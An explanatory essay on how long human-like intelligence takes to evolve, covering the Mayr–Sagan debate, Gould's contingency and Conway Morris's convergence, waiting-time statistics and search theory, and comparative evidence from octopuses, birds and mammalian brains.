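# How long human-like intelligence takes to evolve: contingency, convergence and the evidence of one history

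## The question: was human-like intelligence early, late or lucky?

Human-like intelligence has evolved once on Earth, about 4.5 billion years after the planet formed. Biologists, astronomers and philosophers disagree about whether that outcome was likely and, if it was, whether 4.5 billion years is a short or a long time for it to take. Much of the argument developed around the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), because anyone guessing how many planets have developed radio astronomy has only Earth to go on.

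The timing of human-like intelligence looks strange because life existed for most of Earth's 4.5 billion years without producing anything that could build a telescope, and not much time remains for something else to do so. The Sun is slowly brightening, and *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) assumes that this will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. On that assumption, and counting from the first oceans, humans arrived roughly four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable window, the period in which the planet can support life of their kind.

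Humans appeared late in Earth's history, but that date alone doesn't show whether human-like intelligence evolved slowly or quickly. That depends on how long it takes on average in histories like Earth's. If the average is two billion years, Earth was slow. An average of fifty billion years would mean that Earth was extremely fast and that most planets like it run out of time before intelligence evolves.

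Most of the dates below come from the evidence that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. The date for animals comes from Nautilus' *If the World Began Again, Would Life as We Know It Exist?* (2014) and is the age of the fossils in the Burgess Shale, a rock formation in Canada.

| Transition | Date | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Oceans | 4.4 to 4.2 billion years ago | Earliest point at which life could have begun |
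| Life | 4.1 to 3.5 billion years ago | Older dates rest on chemical traces, younger ones on fossils |
| Eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 1.9 to 1.6 billion years ago | |
| Sexual reproduction | At least 1.2 billion years ago | Possibly as old as the eukaryotes |
| Animals | Diverse by about 520 million years ago | First animals older |
| Humans | About 200,000 years ago | Oldest known artwork about 80,000 years old |

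The gaps between major steps in evolution are very uneven. Roughly two billion years separate the first cells from the first eukaryotes, while the fossil record of diverse animals covers only about the last eighth of Earth's history.

### What has to evolve

Estimates of the odds vary widely depending on how human-like intelligence is defined. Here it means general problem-solving with language and cumulative culture (knowledge that builds up over generations), sufficient to build a technological civilization. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, uses a stricter practical test, the ability to build and operate radio telescopes, because astronomers can search for other radio telescopes with their own.

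Neither definition requires *Homo sapiens*. No extinct species has ever evolved a second time, which Lineweaver cites as Dollo's law, so the chance of *Homo sapiens* evolving again is close to zero. That does not rule out another species evolving to do what humans do. A big brain is not enough to meet either definition, since dolphins have one but don't build anything.

The biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued over the question in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), and both meant roughly this kind of intelligence. Mayr grants some intelligence to ravens, parrots, porpoises, monkeys and apes, but points out that none of them has founded a civilization. Sagan is looking for "the functional equivalent of humans", whatever its shape or chemistry and whether it lives on land, in the sea or in the air.

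Mayr and Sagan did disagree about the last step, from civilization to radio. Mayr counted at least twenty human civilizations, only one of which developed radio. Sagan replied that the Aztecs might also have developed it, in centuries or millennia, if Europeans had not destroyed them. This disagreement hardly matters for a question about billions of years. More importantly, Mayr's main verdict, "an improbability of astronomic dimensions", was about the success of SETI. Three of the six conditions he rated improbable concern sending signals, having suitable sense organs and lasting long enough to make contact, and all three are irrelevant when the question is only whether intelligence evolves.

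### Two meanings of contingency

The debate's best-known image comes from the 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, in which the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and letting it run again. Gould expected any replay to turn out radically different because of contingency, the dependence of an outcome on chance events or earlier states that could easily have been different.

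In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) distinguishes the two ideas joined by the "or" in that definition. One, which he calls unpredictability, is that identical ancestors in identical environments will still evolve differently, because mutations arise at random and in a different order each time. Gould's example was *Pikaia*, a small Burgess Shale animal that was possibly an ancestor of the vertebrates. Many of its contemporaries died out. If the survivors were no better adapted, then survival was largely a matter of chance, and *Pikaia* might have died out instead.

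Beatty's other idea is causal dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on where the process started. A marble at the bottom of a bowl lacks this dependence, because it could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim. Gould held that evolving lineages do depend on their starting points. Whales and fish both lack legs, for reasons to do with swimming, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have the remnants of a pelvis. The ancestor limits the variations on which natural selection can act, and the effects of those limits are visible in its descendants.

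Unpredictability and causal dependence can each occur without the other. The result of a coin toss is unpredictable, but it doesn't depend on the previous toss. If a train ends up in the wrong town because somebody set the points an hour earlier, its destination depends on that earlier event, but no chance was involved after the switch. Beatty also describes a combined sense of contingency, in which earlier states are necessary (or nearly so) for the outcome but not sufficient.

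Gould moved between the two versions with little warning. In one passage he replays the tape "from an identical starting point"; in another he writes "Alter any early event, ever so slightly", and predicts that evolution will go elsewhere. Beatty, in the later essay *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, argues that Gould meant the identical start, since his key thought experiment begins with all the Burgess animals alive and is about which would survive. Removing *Pikaia* before the replay would show that its survival mattered, but not that it survived by luck. McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, keep both readings and add that natural selection can itself be a source of contingency, because what it produces depends on which traits and environments happen to coincide. Showing that selection drove a change therefore does not show that the change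 had to happen.

The distinction matters for waiting times. Unpredictability means that replays from the same starting point would give different dates. Causal dependence means that changing the starting point would shift the whole range of dates. A replay from the Cambrian begins with nucleated cells, sex and animals already present, so even perfect knowledge of Gould's replays would not tell us how long those took to appear.

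### Simpson, Mayr, Sagan, Gould and Conway Morris

The standard case against a second humanity comes from another palaeontologist, George Gaylord Simpson, in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964). According to Conway Morris (2003), in *The non-prevalence of humanoids?*, Simpson thought habitable planets fairly scarce and the origin of life less likely still, but took the universe to be so large that many planets must have life anyway. But he argued that humans stand at the end of one long sequence of causes, and daviddarling.info quotes him as writing, "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist." Simpson's earlier *Historical Science* (1963) distinguished a chemical reaction, which is not historical in this sense, from Lavoisier's first performance of an experiment, which grew out of his earlier life, shaped what came later and never recurred.

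Simpson's argument seems right about *Homo sapiens*, but close to trivial, since every species results from some chain of events. It is much weaker against Sagan's functional equivalents, and it doesn't account for time. *Evolutionary contingency and SETI revisited* similarly argues that Simpson's supporters tend to reduce his argument to a remark about contingency and overlook its assumption that certain processes are timeless, when they probably change over time.

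Mayr counted the lineages that never produced high intelligence. Bacteria and their relatives were the only life for two billion years and split into perhaps 50 to 100 lineages, none of which led to intelligence. Among the multicellular groups that came later, fungi and plants never produced it. Only the chordates did among 60 to 80 animal phyla, and only the primates among some 24 orders of mammals. Mayr guessed that as many as 50 billion species have lived and that one of them reached the level needed for a civilization. Eyes, by contrast, evolved scores of times. He offered two explanations. Natural selection may not favour high intelligence, since millions of species do well without it. Or high intelligence may be extraordinarily hard to acquire, since brains use a lot of energy and, on one account he cites, large ones could not evolve until mothers no longer needed their arms for climbing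 and could carry helpless infants.

Mayr's estimate of 50 billion species is rough. He based it on 30 million living species and an average species lifetime of 100,000 years, which would give about a trillion if diversity had always been at today's level. The bigger problem is that one success in 50 billion species, on a planet that has had 50 billion species, is one success per planet. Mayr's tally is therefore compatible with a galaxy in which most living worlds end up with a civilization.

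Sagan posed a dilemma. If we can legitimately extrapolate from Earth, a typical inhabited planet produces intelligence well within the life of its star. If not, we can't rely on the one-in-50-billion figure either. In his closing reply, Mayr questioned whether other planets have many species but did not address the dilemma.

Sagan's other argument was that each route to intelligence may be very unlikely, but there may be a great many of them. If there are a thousand independent routes, each with a one in 500 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 percent. This calculation depends on the routes being independent. If every route requires a nucleated cell, and the chance of nucleated cells evolving is one in a million, the total chance cannot exceed one in a million, however many routes branch off later. A required transition that would normally take longer than the habitable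 window is called a hard step. Sagan did not know how many routes there were, and he conceded that his arguments were not compelling, but added that the opposing ones were not either.

Gould's position is less clear than his reputation suggests. In 1989 he wrote that if the tape of life were replayed, the chance of anything like human intelligence would become "vanishingly small", a view close to Mayr's. Yet in 1982 he had signed Sagan's petition in favour of searching for extraterrestrial intelligence, although he could have supported a search without expecting it to succeed. According to *SETI in vivo* (2017), he also allowed in 1985 that intelligence was an attainable evolutionary niche, while remaining unsure what form of creature might fill it. That remark separates the question of whether intelligence can evolve from the question of what kind of creature would have it, a distinction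 the tape metaphor tends to blur.

Simon Conway Morris, whose work on the Burgess fossils Gould relied on, came to nearly the opposite view. His evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. Organisms face the same physics and have a finite number of ways to survive, so natural selection keeps producing the same few designs. American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017) quotes him as saying that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." He thinks that if apes had not evolved large brains, dolphins or crows might have filled the place that humans now occupy. Lineweaver objects that such animals share too much ancestry to count as independent trials, and the dispute depends on comparisons of living and fossil species. Conway Morris still doesn't expect intelligent life to be common in the galaxy, because he considers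 the origin of life the truly improbable event, as Times Higher Education's *No banana-eating snakes or flying donkeys are to be found here* reports. He and Simpson could therefore both predict that we will find no signals from other civilizations, though they disagree about nearly every step of the reasoning.

### Eventually, and in time

When challenged about accidents in evolution, Conway Morris told Nautilus, "The question is one of time scales." He believes that, given enough years and enough mutating genomes, selection will reach the same adaptations whatever happens along the way. This view sets no limit on how long those adaptations might take to evolve.

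A simple model assumes that intelligence has a constant chance of appearing per unit of time, with an expected time of τ, on a planet that stays habitable for a period T. The chance that it appears within that period is then 1 − e^(−T/τ). If T is 5.5 billion years, an expected time of 2 billion years gives a 94 percent chance, 20 billion gives 24 percent, and 100 billion gives 5 percent. With unlimited time, all three would approach certainty. A believer in convergence can therefore accept the 100-billion-year figure and still think intelligence is inevitable given enough time, but will then agree with Mayr that most planets with life never produce a civilization.

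Sagan guessed that the probability of technical intelligence evolving on a planet starts very low, reaches something like 50 percent at 5 billion years and approaches 100 percent at 10 billion. He fitted this curve to one point, the 4.6 billion years that Earth took. He also assumed that Earth had another 5 billion years of evolution ahead of it, whereas Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use 0.8 to 1.3 billion. With their figure, a planet like Earth runs out of time soon after the curve passes 50 percent, so its chance of evolving technical intelligence is little better than even.

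That one point is biased by an observation selection effect, which arises when the evidence can only come from cases that meet some condition. In a marathon with a six-hour limit, for example, every runner whom a reporter meets at the finish took less than six hours, even if the average entrant would need nine. Similarly, people asking about their own origins can only live on a planet where every transition they required happened before the window closed. Sagan argued that life must start easily, since on Earth it appeared almost "as soon as conditions permit". Scientific American's *Maybe Life in the Cosmos Is Rare After All* objects that he left out the observers, who might not have had time to evolve after a slow start. Mayr's count of species has the same weakness. If the true rate were one success in 50 trillion species, only about one planet in a thousand with a history as rich as Earth's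 would produce any observers to do the counting, and almost all of those observers would still find exactly one success.

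## What it means to average over alternative histories

The expected time for human-like intelligence to evolve is an average over alternative histories, so it is undefined until those histories are specified. An alternative history is one possible course of evolution from a stated starting point under stated conditions. Changing the starting point or the conditions can change the average by orders of magnitude.

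### Choosing the starting point and the conditions

A replay could start from the young Earth, the first eukaryote, the first animals or the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, which lived less than 10 million years ago. Each starting point asks a different question and gives a different waiting time for the same history. A replay from the young Earth still has to produce life, eukaryotes and animals, and could get stuck before any of them, whereas a replay from the common ancestor starts with a social ape that already has a fairly large brain. Someone could consistently believe that such apes usually develop technology within 50 million years and that a young Earth would need 50 trillion years on average.

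The average also depends on whether the star, the geology and the asteroid impacts stay as they were or vary from one history to the next. For example, an impact killed off the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If every replay from the first animals includes that impact on the same date, every replay loses its largest land animals then. If impacts fall at random, some replays get a similar one earlier, some later and some not at all. Fixed impacts are the right choice for asking what evolution would do on this particular planet, and random ones for guessing how many Earth-like planets produce a civilization.

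Holding the Sun fixed also fixes the deadline for intelligence to evolve, because the Sun brightens on the same schedule whatever happens to life on Earth. Geology is harder to hold fixed, since life changes it. Photosynthetic microbes put the oxygen into Earth's atmosphere, so if a replay starts before they evolved, we can't assume Earth's oxygen history without also assuming that photosynthesis evolves when it did.

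Something also has to differ between the replays. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life*, a blog post, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers points out that if the laws of nature are deterministic, Gould's replay from an identical starting point will give an identical result. Every history would then take exactly 4.5 billion years, and there would be nothing to average. Wagenmakers offers three ways out, each with a difficulty:

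- The universe may not be deterministic, although it is unclear how much quantum chance affects events as large as asteroid strikes.
- Each replay may start from a slightly different state, with differences too small for a human observer to notice. A sceptic can then ask why those other worlds are relevant.
- The probability may describe what a human-like observer could reasonably have predicted at the start. It then depends on what the observer knows, and an almost omniscient one would have been nearly certain that humans would evolve.

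Small differences at the start suit the question here best, because other Earth-like planets really would differ from Earth in countless small ways.

Nobody can list all the alternative histories. *The Cosmic Zoo* argues that the evolution of particular organisms is unpredictable even in principle, so general claims about evolution need a simplified model. Its model uses major steps, such as photosynthesis and multicellular life. The timing models later in the debate also use major steps, treating a history as a list of transitions with a waiting time for each.

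### Four measures of a waiting time

Once the set of histories is chosen, at least four numbers can describe how long they take. The mean time, defined here as the expected time, is the average over all the histories with no deadline. The median time is the time by which half of them have succeeded. The chance of success by a deadline is the share that succeed within, say, 5 billion years (5 Gyr). The mean time among the successes is the average over only the histories that succeed by the deadline.

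In the constant-rate model described earlier, the time to success has mean τ and median about 0.69τ. Among histories that succeed by a deadline T, the mean time is τ − T/(e^(T/τ) − 1). The table applies these formulas, and the earlier one for the chance of success by T, to four invented sets of histories with a deadline of 5 Gyr.

| Set of histories | Mean | Median | Success within 5 Gyr | Mean among those successes |
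|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have an expected time of 500 Gyr | 500 Gyr | 347 Gyr | 1% | 2.5 Gyr |
| Half have 1 Gyr, half have 1,000 Gyr | 500 Gyr | 5.3 Gyr | 50% | 1.0 Gyr |
| All have an expected time of 1,000 Gyr | 1,000 Gyr | 693 Gyr | 0.5% | 2.5 Gyr |
| Nine in ten have 1 Gyr, one in ten never succeeds | Infinite | 0.8 Gyr | 89% | 1.0 Gyr |

A mean time of 500 Gyr is compatible with either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of success within 5 Gyr. In the half-and-half set, the fast histories have a mean of 1 Gyr and the slow ones a mean of 1,000 Gyr. Almost all the fast histories and almost none of the slow ones succeed within 5 Gyr, so the overall chance is about 50 percent. The overall mean is (1 + 1,000)/2, or about 500 Gyr, and almost all of it comes from the slow half.

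Whether Earth was fast or slow therefore depends on the measure. If Earth belonged to the half-and-half set, its 4.5 Gyr would be less than a hundredth of the mean, slightly below the median, and more than four times the average for histories that succeed within 5 Gyr.

The set in which every history has an expected time of 1,000 Gyr shows how misleading successes can be. Only one history in 200 succeeds within 5 Gyr. The chance of success per year is constant, and so few histories succeed that nearly all are still waiting at the end. The successes therefore fall almost evenly across the 5 Gyr and average about 2.5 Gyr, which makes each look about 400 times faster than the mean. The figure would be almost the same if the expected time were 100 Gyr or a million Gyr. (This is for a single step; several hard steps in sequence push the successes later.)

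If even a tiny share of the histories never succeeds, the mean time is infinite. The other measures can still be informative. If one history in ten never succeeds, for example, 89 percent still succeed within 5 billion years, and the median is under 1 billion years.

Extinction is one way a history can permanently fail to produce human-like intelligence. In *Failure of the fittest*, Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026) modelled asexual populations whose environment changes at a steady speed. The population size needed to keep the best-adapted individuals grows exponentially with that speed. Without those individuals, even fairly large populations die out at speeds that were survivable in earlier models. Losing one population is far less drastic than losing all life on a planet, but the mean time to human-like intelligence is infinite if even some histories end with all life extinct.

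The chance of success by a deadline is therefore a safer measure than the mean for estimating how many planets produce intelligence. The mean is useful for other purposes, such as estimating the total resources needed for a process that has to run until it succeeds, but only if dead ends are impossible or have been excluded.

### Different planets, or one unknown rate

The half-and-half example has two interpretations. Planets may differ, perhaps because some early accident makes intelligence easy on half of them and very hard on the rest. Or all planets may share a single rate, and we give even odds to 1 Gyr and 1,000 Gyr because we don't know which is right. For a single run, both interpretations give the same mean, median and chance of success.

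The two cases give different predictions when the run is repeated. Suppose one planet has gone 5 Gyr without producing intelligence. If planets differ independently, the next one still has a 50 percent chance of producing it within 5 Gyr. If they share one rate, the failure is strong evidence that the rate is the slow one, and the next planet's chance drops to about 1.2 percent. With a shared rate, a success on the first planet would raise that chance to about 99 percent.

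With ten planets, the chance that at least one succeeds within 5 Gyr is 99.9 percent if their rates vary independently, but only 52 percent if they share a rate. A galaxy with billions of Earth-like planets would contain many civilizations in the first case. In the second, it might have intelligence on almost every such planet or on only one in 200. Even one in 200 would mean many civilizations, but only because the slow rate in this example is fairly high. With a slow rate of one success per trillion trillion years, the galaxy would probably have either a great many civilizations or none.

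On either interpretation, a planet where human-like intelligence has not evolved after 5 Gyr probably has a slow rate, and the remaining wait is on average another 993 Gyr. Starting again with a new planet (or a new digital run) would help if rates differ between planets, but hardly at all if all planets share one rate.

Which interpretation applies can also depend on the starting point, which is another case of Beatty's causal dependence. Suppose the fast and slow planets differ because of their genetic codes, which were settled before the first eukaryote. Replays from the young Earth would then vary in rate, because each could end up with a different code, while replays from the first eukaryote would all inherit the same code and share a rate. We couldn't learn from these later replays how common the fast codes are.

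### Why waiting times differ so much

In the theory of evolutionary search, slow histories can take far more than 1,000 times as long as fast ones. The theory usually describes evolution as movement on a fitness landscape, a map of genetic sequences in which neighbours differ by one mutation and height represents reproductive success. Selection moves a population uphill. Where the landscape is flat, selection has no differences in fitness to act on, and the population drifts at random.

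*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) analyses a puzzle from the biologist Richard Dawkins about spelling METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL by spinning the wheels of a lock. The target has L = 23 letters from an alphabet of b = 26. On each try, a wrong letter changes with probability μ and becomes correct with probability p = μ/b. In the table, μ is 1, so every wrong letter changes on every try.

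| Type of search | Expected number of tries | For 23 letters | At one try per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: all letters must be right at once | b^L | 3.5 × 10^32 | About 10^25 years |
| Ordered: correct letters stay, but must come in sequence | L/p − (L − 1) | 576 | About 10 minutes |
| Unordered: correct letters stay, in any order | About (ln L + γ)/p, where γ ≈ 0.58 | About 97 | About a minute and a half |

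In a random search, each try has a one in b^L chance of getting the whole phrase, so it takes b^L tries on average. In an ordered search, each letter takes about 26 tries, so 23 letters take about 598. The formula subtracts 22 because one try sometimes gets several letters in a row. In an unordered search, all the wrong letters change at the same time, so the total wait is only as long as the wait for the slowest letter.

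The puzzle is a way of asking how long something complex would take to arise if it needed L particular changes, though evolution has no target phrase. The difference between ordered and unordered search reflects the need for every intermediate organism to survive. Arthur compares this to turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. Four changes are enough if any string is allowed, but if each step has to be a real word, the shortest route he gives takes five. For some pairs of words there may be no route.

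Keeping correct letters remains an advantage even when mutation is very slow. If each letter changed only once in 100 million tries, the ordered search would take about 60 billion tries, still a tiny fraction of the 3.5 × 10^32 that the random search needs. Adding more tries helps the random search very little. A billion random tries can be expected to find a sequence of about 6 letters, and a billion individuals making a billion tries each can find about 12. Arthur makes the same point about luck across planets. By his formula, a trillion planets would add only eight or nine letters.

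The same formula explains how one step can take 1 Gyr and a similar one 1,000 Gyr. With the four letters of DNA, five extra changes that all have to occur together multiply the expected time by 4^5, or about 1,000. If selection favours each change separately, five extra changes add at most five more waits. So a biological difference far too small to see in a fossil could determine whether a transition normally fits within a planet's habitable window.

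Herbert Wilf and Warren Ewens used this contrast in *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) to answer the claim that evolution has not had enough time. A 2010 post with the same title on the blog Why Evolution Is True gives an example with 20,000 genes, each with a one in 40 chance of a favourable change in each round. If all the changes had to come in the same round, the wait would be about 10^32,000 rounds. If each favourable change is kept, the wait is about 400 rounds. The smaller number is a best case, because it assumes that every gene can improve separately and in any order. It is enough to refute the argument that evolution is impossible, but it is no use for estimating how long eukaryotes should take to evolve.

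In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how the time needed to discover a new function grows with the length L of the DNA sequence involved. Computer scientists distinguish polynomial time, which grows like L² or L³, from exponential time, which multiplies by some factor with each added letter and soon becomes impossibly long. In the simplest version of the model, a sequence performs the function if it differs from an ideal one at no more than a fraction c of its positions, and all sequences that don't perform it are equally fit.

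The discovery time is exponential if c is below 3/4 and polynomial otherwise. The threshold comes from random drift. A mutation at a correct position always makes it wrong, while a mutation at a wrong position makes it correct only one time in three. These effects balance when three-quarters of the positions are wrong, so drift moves sequences back toward that distance from the ideal.

The supplement, *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, gives figures for a sequence of 1,000 letters, about the length of an average bacterial gene. If the function tolerates errors at up to three-quarters of the positions, drift takes about 2,700 generations to reach a working sequence. If it tolerates errors at up to half, the expected time is about 10^65 generations, and at up to a third it is about 10^170. Bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations in 4 billion years.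 In that time, even 10^24 independent searches for the target that tolerates errors at half its positions, all starting far away, would have less than a 10^−26 chance of even one success. Having many targets scattered at random does not necessarily help, and a fitness slope leading up to each one does not help if most starting points are too far away to be on it.

Evolution does find new functions, and Chatterjee and colleagues propose that it does so by repeatedly starting from sequences close to a target. Gene duplication, for example, might keep producing sequences only k mutations away. For a sequence of L letters, about L(4L)^k such starts are enough for near-certain success in polynomial time, even without selection. With 1,000 letters and k = 2, that is 16 billion starts. The expected time for any single search is still exponential, because most searches drift away from the target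 and take extremely long to return. The mean time for one search is therefore a poor guide to how soon the first of many will succeed. Pavlogiannis (2014), in *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length*, mentions another way to avoid exponential time, in which the sequence consists of many short parts that evolve independently and are preserved once they succeed.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2014) objects that mathematicians can get any search time, from logarithmic to exponential, by choosing the landscape, and that Chatterjee et al. chose peaks surrounded by wide flat areas. He calls their solution a tautology because it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. He also cites an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our lineage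 split from that of chimpanzees, which suggests that useful sequences are not always far away.

Wilke is right that only evidence can settle which fitness landscapes are typical. But evidence that most adaptations are easy wouldn't show that all of them are. A history can contain millions of quick adaptations and still depend on one or two transitions that had to cross flat regions of the landscape, and those transitions would account for nearly all of its expected time.

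Selection at every step doesn't guarantee fast evolution either. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, describes landscapes with a single peak that can be reached from anywhere by an uphill path of fewer than n steps, where n is the number of genes. Populations on them can still be expected to take enormously longer routes uphill. But according to *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019), every uphill route is short if the interactions between genes that decide whether a mutation helps or harms form a tree, with no loops.

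Random differences between landscapes can also make the mean useless, even when there are no dead ends. *Tempo and mode in quasispecies evolution* describes simulations of very large populations on 500,000 landscapes with randomly assigned fitness values. In one version, the most common time to reach the highest peak was about 7 steps, but a small share of populations took far longer. *Punctuated evolution for the quasispecies model*, which covers similar simulations, treats the probability of a wait of T steps as falling roughly as 1/T² for large T. Such a distribution has an infinite mean, even though every population eventually arrives and half of them arrive quickly.

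## Living and fossil animals: how often complex intelligence evolved

If a trait evolved several times in separate lineages, it probably doesn't take extremely long to evolve from the point where those lineages split. Comparing species can therefore help show which steps towards human-like intelligence were slow. It also avoids part of the observation selection effect. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry. But Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that nothing guarantees they will find that intelligence, or any step towards it, evolved twice or outside that ancestry.

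Echolocation is a simple example. Human ancestors didn't need it, so finding it on Earth is ordinary evidence. Suppose we start out evenly divided between a theory on which 1 percent of planets with observers have echolocation and a theory on which they all do. Finding it here makes the second theory 100 times as likely as the first. (This treats Earth as a random draw from the planets with observers, an application of the self-sampling assumption.)

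Suppose that simple nervous systems lead to tool-making animals on only one planet in a million. Observers on that planet would still find one such lineage, their own. If each lineage needed the same luck separately, the observers would have only about a one in a million chance of finding a second, so a second lineage would be very strong evidence that the step is easier than that. But if both lineages succeeded because they inherited the same lucky feature, we would learn very little from the second about how rare that feature was.

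### Octopuses, birds, elephants and dolphins

Most of the table below comes from Shulman and Bostrom. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) adds the parrot Alex and the octopuses' jars and shells. *Memory for own actions in parrots* adds the macaws and the comparison of brain sizes, and Lineweaver gives the date for dolphins.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | What that ancestor was like | Abilities of the living animals |
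|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Tiny and wormlike, with an extremely primitive nervous system | Use tools, communicate visually, unscrew jar lids, carry shells as shields |
| Crows, ravens and parrots | About 300 to 320 million years ago | Lizard-like, with a vertebrate brain | Crows make tools; Alex could count and identify objects; macaws remember their own actions |
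| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | An early mammal | Use tools, have a sense of number, pass the mirror test for self-recognition |
| Dolphins | About 85 million years ago | An early mammal with a small brain | Relative brain size matched only by primates, crows and parrots |

In the best-known test, a crow named Betty was given a straight piece of wire and food in a small bucket at the bottom of a vertical tube. Without any training, she bent the wire into a hook and pulled the bucket out. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, pass on ways of using them, and deceive one another to protect their food stores. When tested, macaws recalled what they had just done far more often than chance would predict, and about as well as mammals in similar tests.

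Octopuses are the most informative case because their common ancestor with humans had so little to pass on. The same worm was also an ancestor of earthworms, and almost everything that distinguishes an octopus's brain from an earthworm's evolved separately from ours. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do. Elephants and dolphins test a much shorter stretch of the route, since they started with a mammal's brain and enlarged it. (Mayr, who thought high intelligence had evolved only once, was prepared to count octopuses and their relatives as a doubtful second case of intelligence of some kind.)

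### Neuron counts

Crows and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams, compared with about 400 grams for a chimpanzee, yet *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* rates their cognitive abilities as equal to those of great apes. Such small brains can support these abilities partly because bird neurons are packed very closely together. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* cites a count in which parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

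In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (2022), Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues assembled neuron counts for 251 species of amniotes (reptiles, birds and mammals). Birds have on average about 21 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body mass, and mammals about 20 times as many. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons, half as many as a goldcrest, a bird that weighs 4.5 grams. The gap is widest in the cerebellum. In the telencephalon, traditionally considered the seat of higher cognition, birds have about 17 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body mass, and mammals about 9 times as many.

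Kverková and colleagues then looked for points on the evolutionary tree where the relation between brain size and neuron number changed, and found only four major shifts in more than 300 million years. Two happened on the branches leading to birds and to mammals. The other two came later, one in monkeys and apes and one in the core land birds, a group that includes hawks, owls, songbirds and parrots. For a given brain size, core land birds ended up with a similar number of neurons to monkeys and apes.

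This is convergence, but four shifts in 300 million years is not many, and living reptiles show none despite having had just as long. Kverková and colleagues acknowledge that studying more species might reveal more shifts. Crows and parrots should count as one case here, because both are core land birds and inherited the same shift.

Warm blood may explain the pattern. Neurons use a lot of energy even at rest, so an animal that survives by saving energy can't support many of them. A warm-blooded animal already has to eat far more, so extra neurons increase its energy needs by a smaller proportion. The naked mole-rat, a mammal with a low metabolic rate and poor control of its temperature, fits this account because neurons in its telencephalon are about as sparse as a reptile's. If the account is right, the time needed to evolve a crow or an ape includes the time needed to evolve warm blood.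 Octopuses are cold-blooded, however, so not all animal intelligence requires warm blood.

Neuron counts are also a rough guide to what an animal can do. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that their correlation with cognitive performance is too noisy to predict a species' behaviour. Several critics it cites think the problem is worst when comparing distant relatives whose brains are organised differently, as those of crows and monkeys are.

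### Whether birds and mammals evolved their circuits separately

Birds have no neocortex, the six-layered outer part of the brain that mammals use for reasoning and humans for language. They do much of the equivalent work in the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), which has no such layers. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten mapped the wiring of the DVR, found that it resembled that of the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuits from a common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have. He concluded that they had evolved independently. Whether birds and mammals count as one case of complex circuitry evolving or two depends on which of them was right.

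Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 bear on this. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have sensory circuits in which one type of neuron receives signals from the thalamus, a second combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. The team worked out the order in which a chick builds these circuits by injecting chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that labels newly formed cells.

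The receiving neurons form first in the chick's DVR, whereas a mouse makes other cortical neurons before them. The last cortical neurons to form in a mouse combine signals in the circuit, but the last neurons to form in the chick's DVR are not part of it. Geckos have one circuit that forms in the mammal's order and another that forms in the bird's. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, also mature into different types in chicks and mice, while inhibitory neurons, which dampen signals, are very similar. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and converged on the same function.

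Their argument assumes that circuits with a common origin would still grow from the same region in the same way. The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, gives some reason to doubt this. In chickens, neurons in two distant parts of the pallium come to use very similar genes late in development, so where a neuron starts does not always predict what it becomes. But the study also found that most inhibitory neuron types are shared by birds, mammals and reptiles, while the excitatory types outside the hippocampal regions have diverged.

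The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. These stretches were very similar in mammals and birds for inhibitory neurons and for cells other than neurons, which suggests some common inheritance. A later study of turtles and geckos, *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, also supports this. It found features of the DVR and other regions that probably go back to the last common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals.

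Specialists disagree about whether the papers support Puelles or Karten. Maria Tosches, who wrote a commentary on the papers for *Science*, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, a former postdoc of Karten's, thought the results were closer to Karten's view. On either reading, birds and mammals can be treated as two largely separate cases of complex circuitry, provided that the starting point is a working vertebrate brain.

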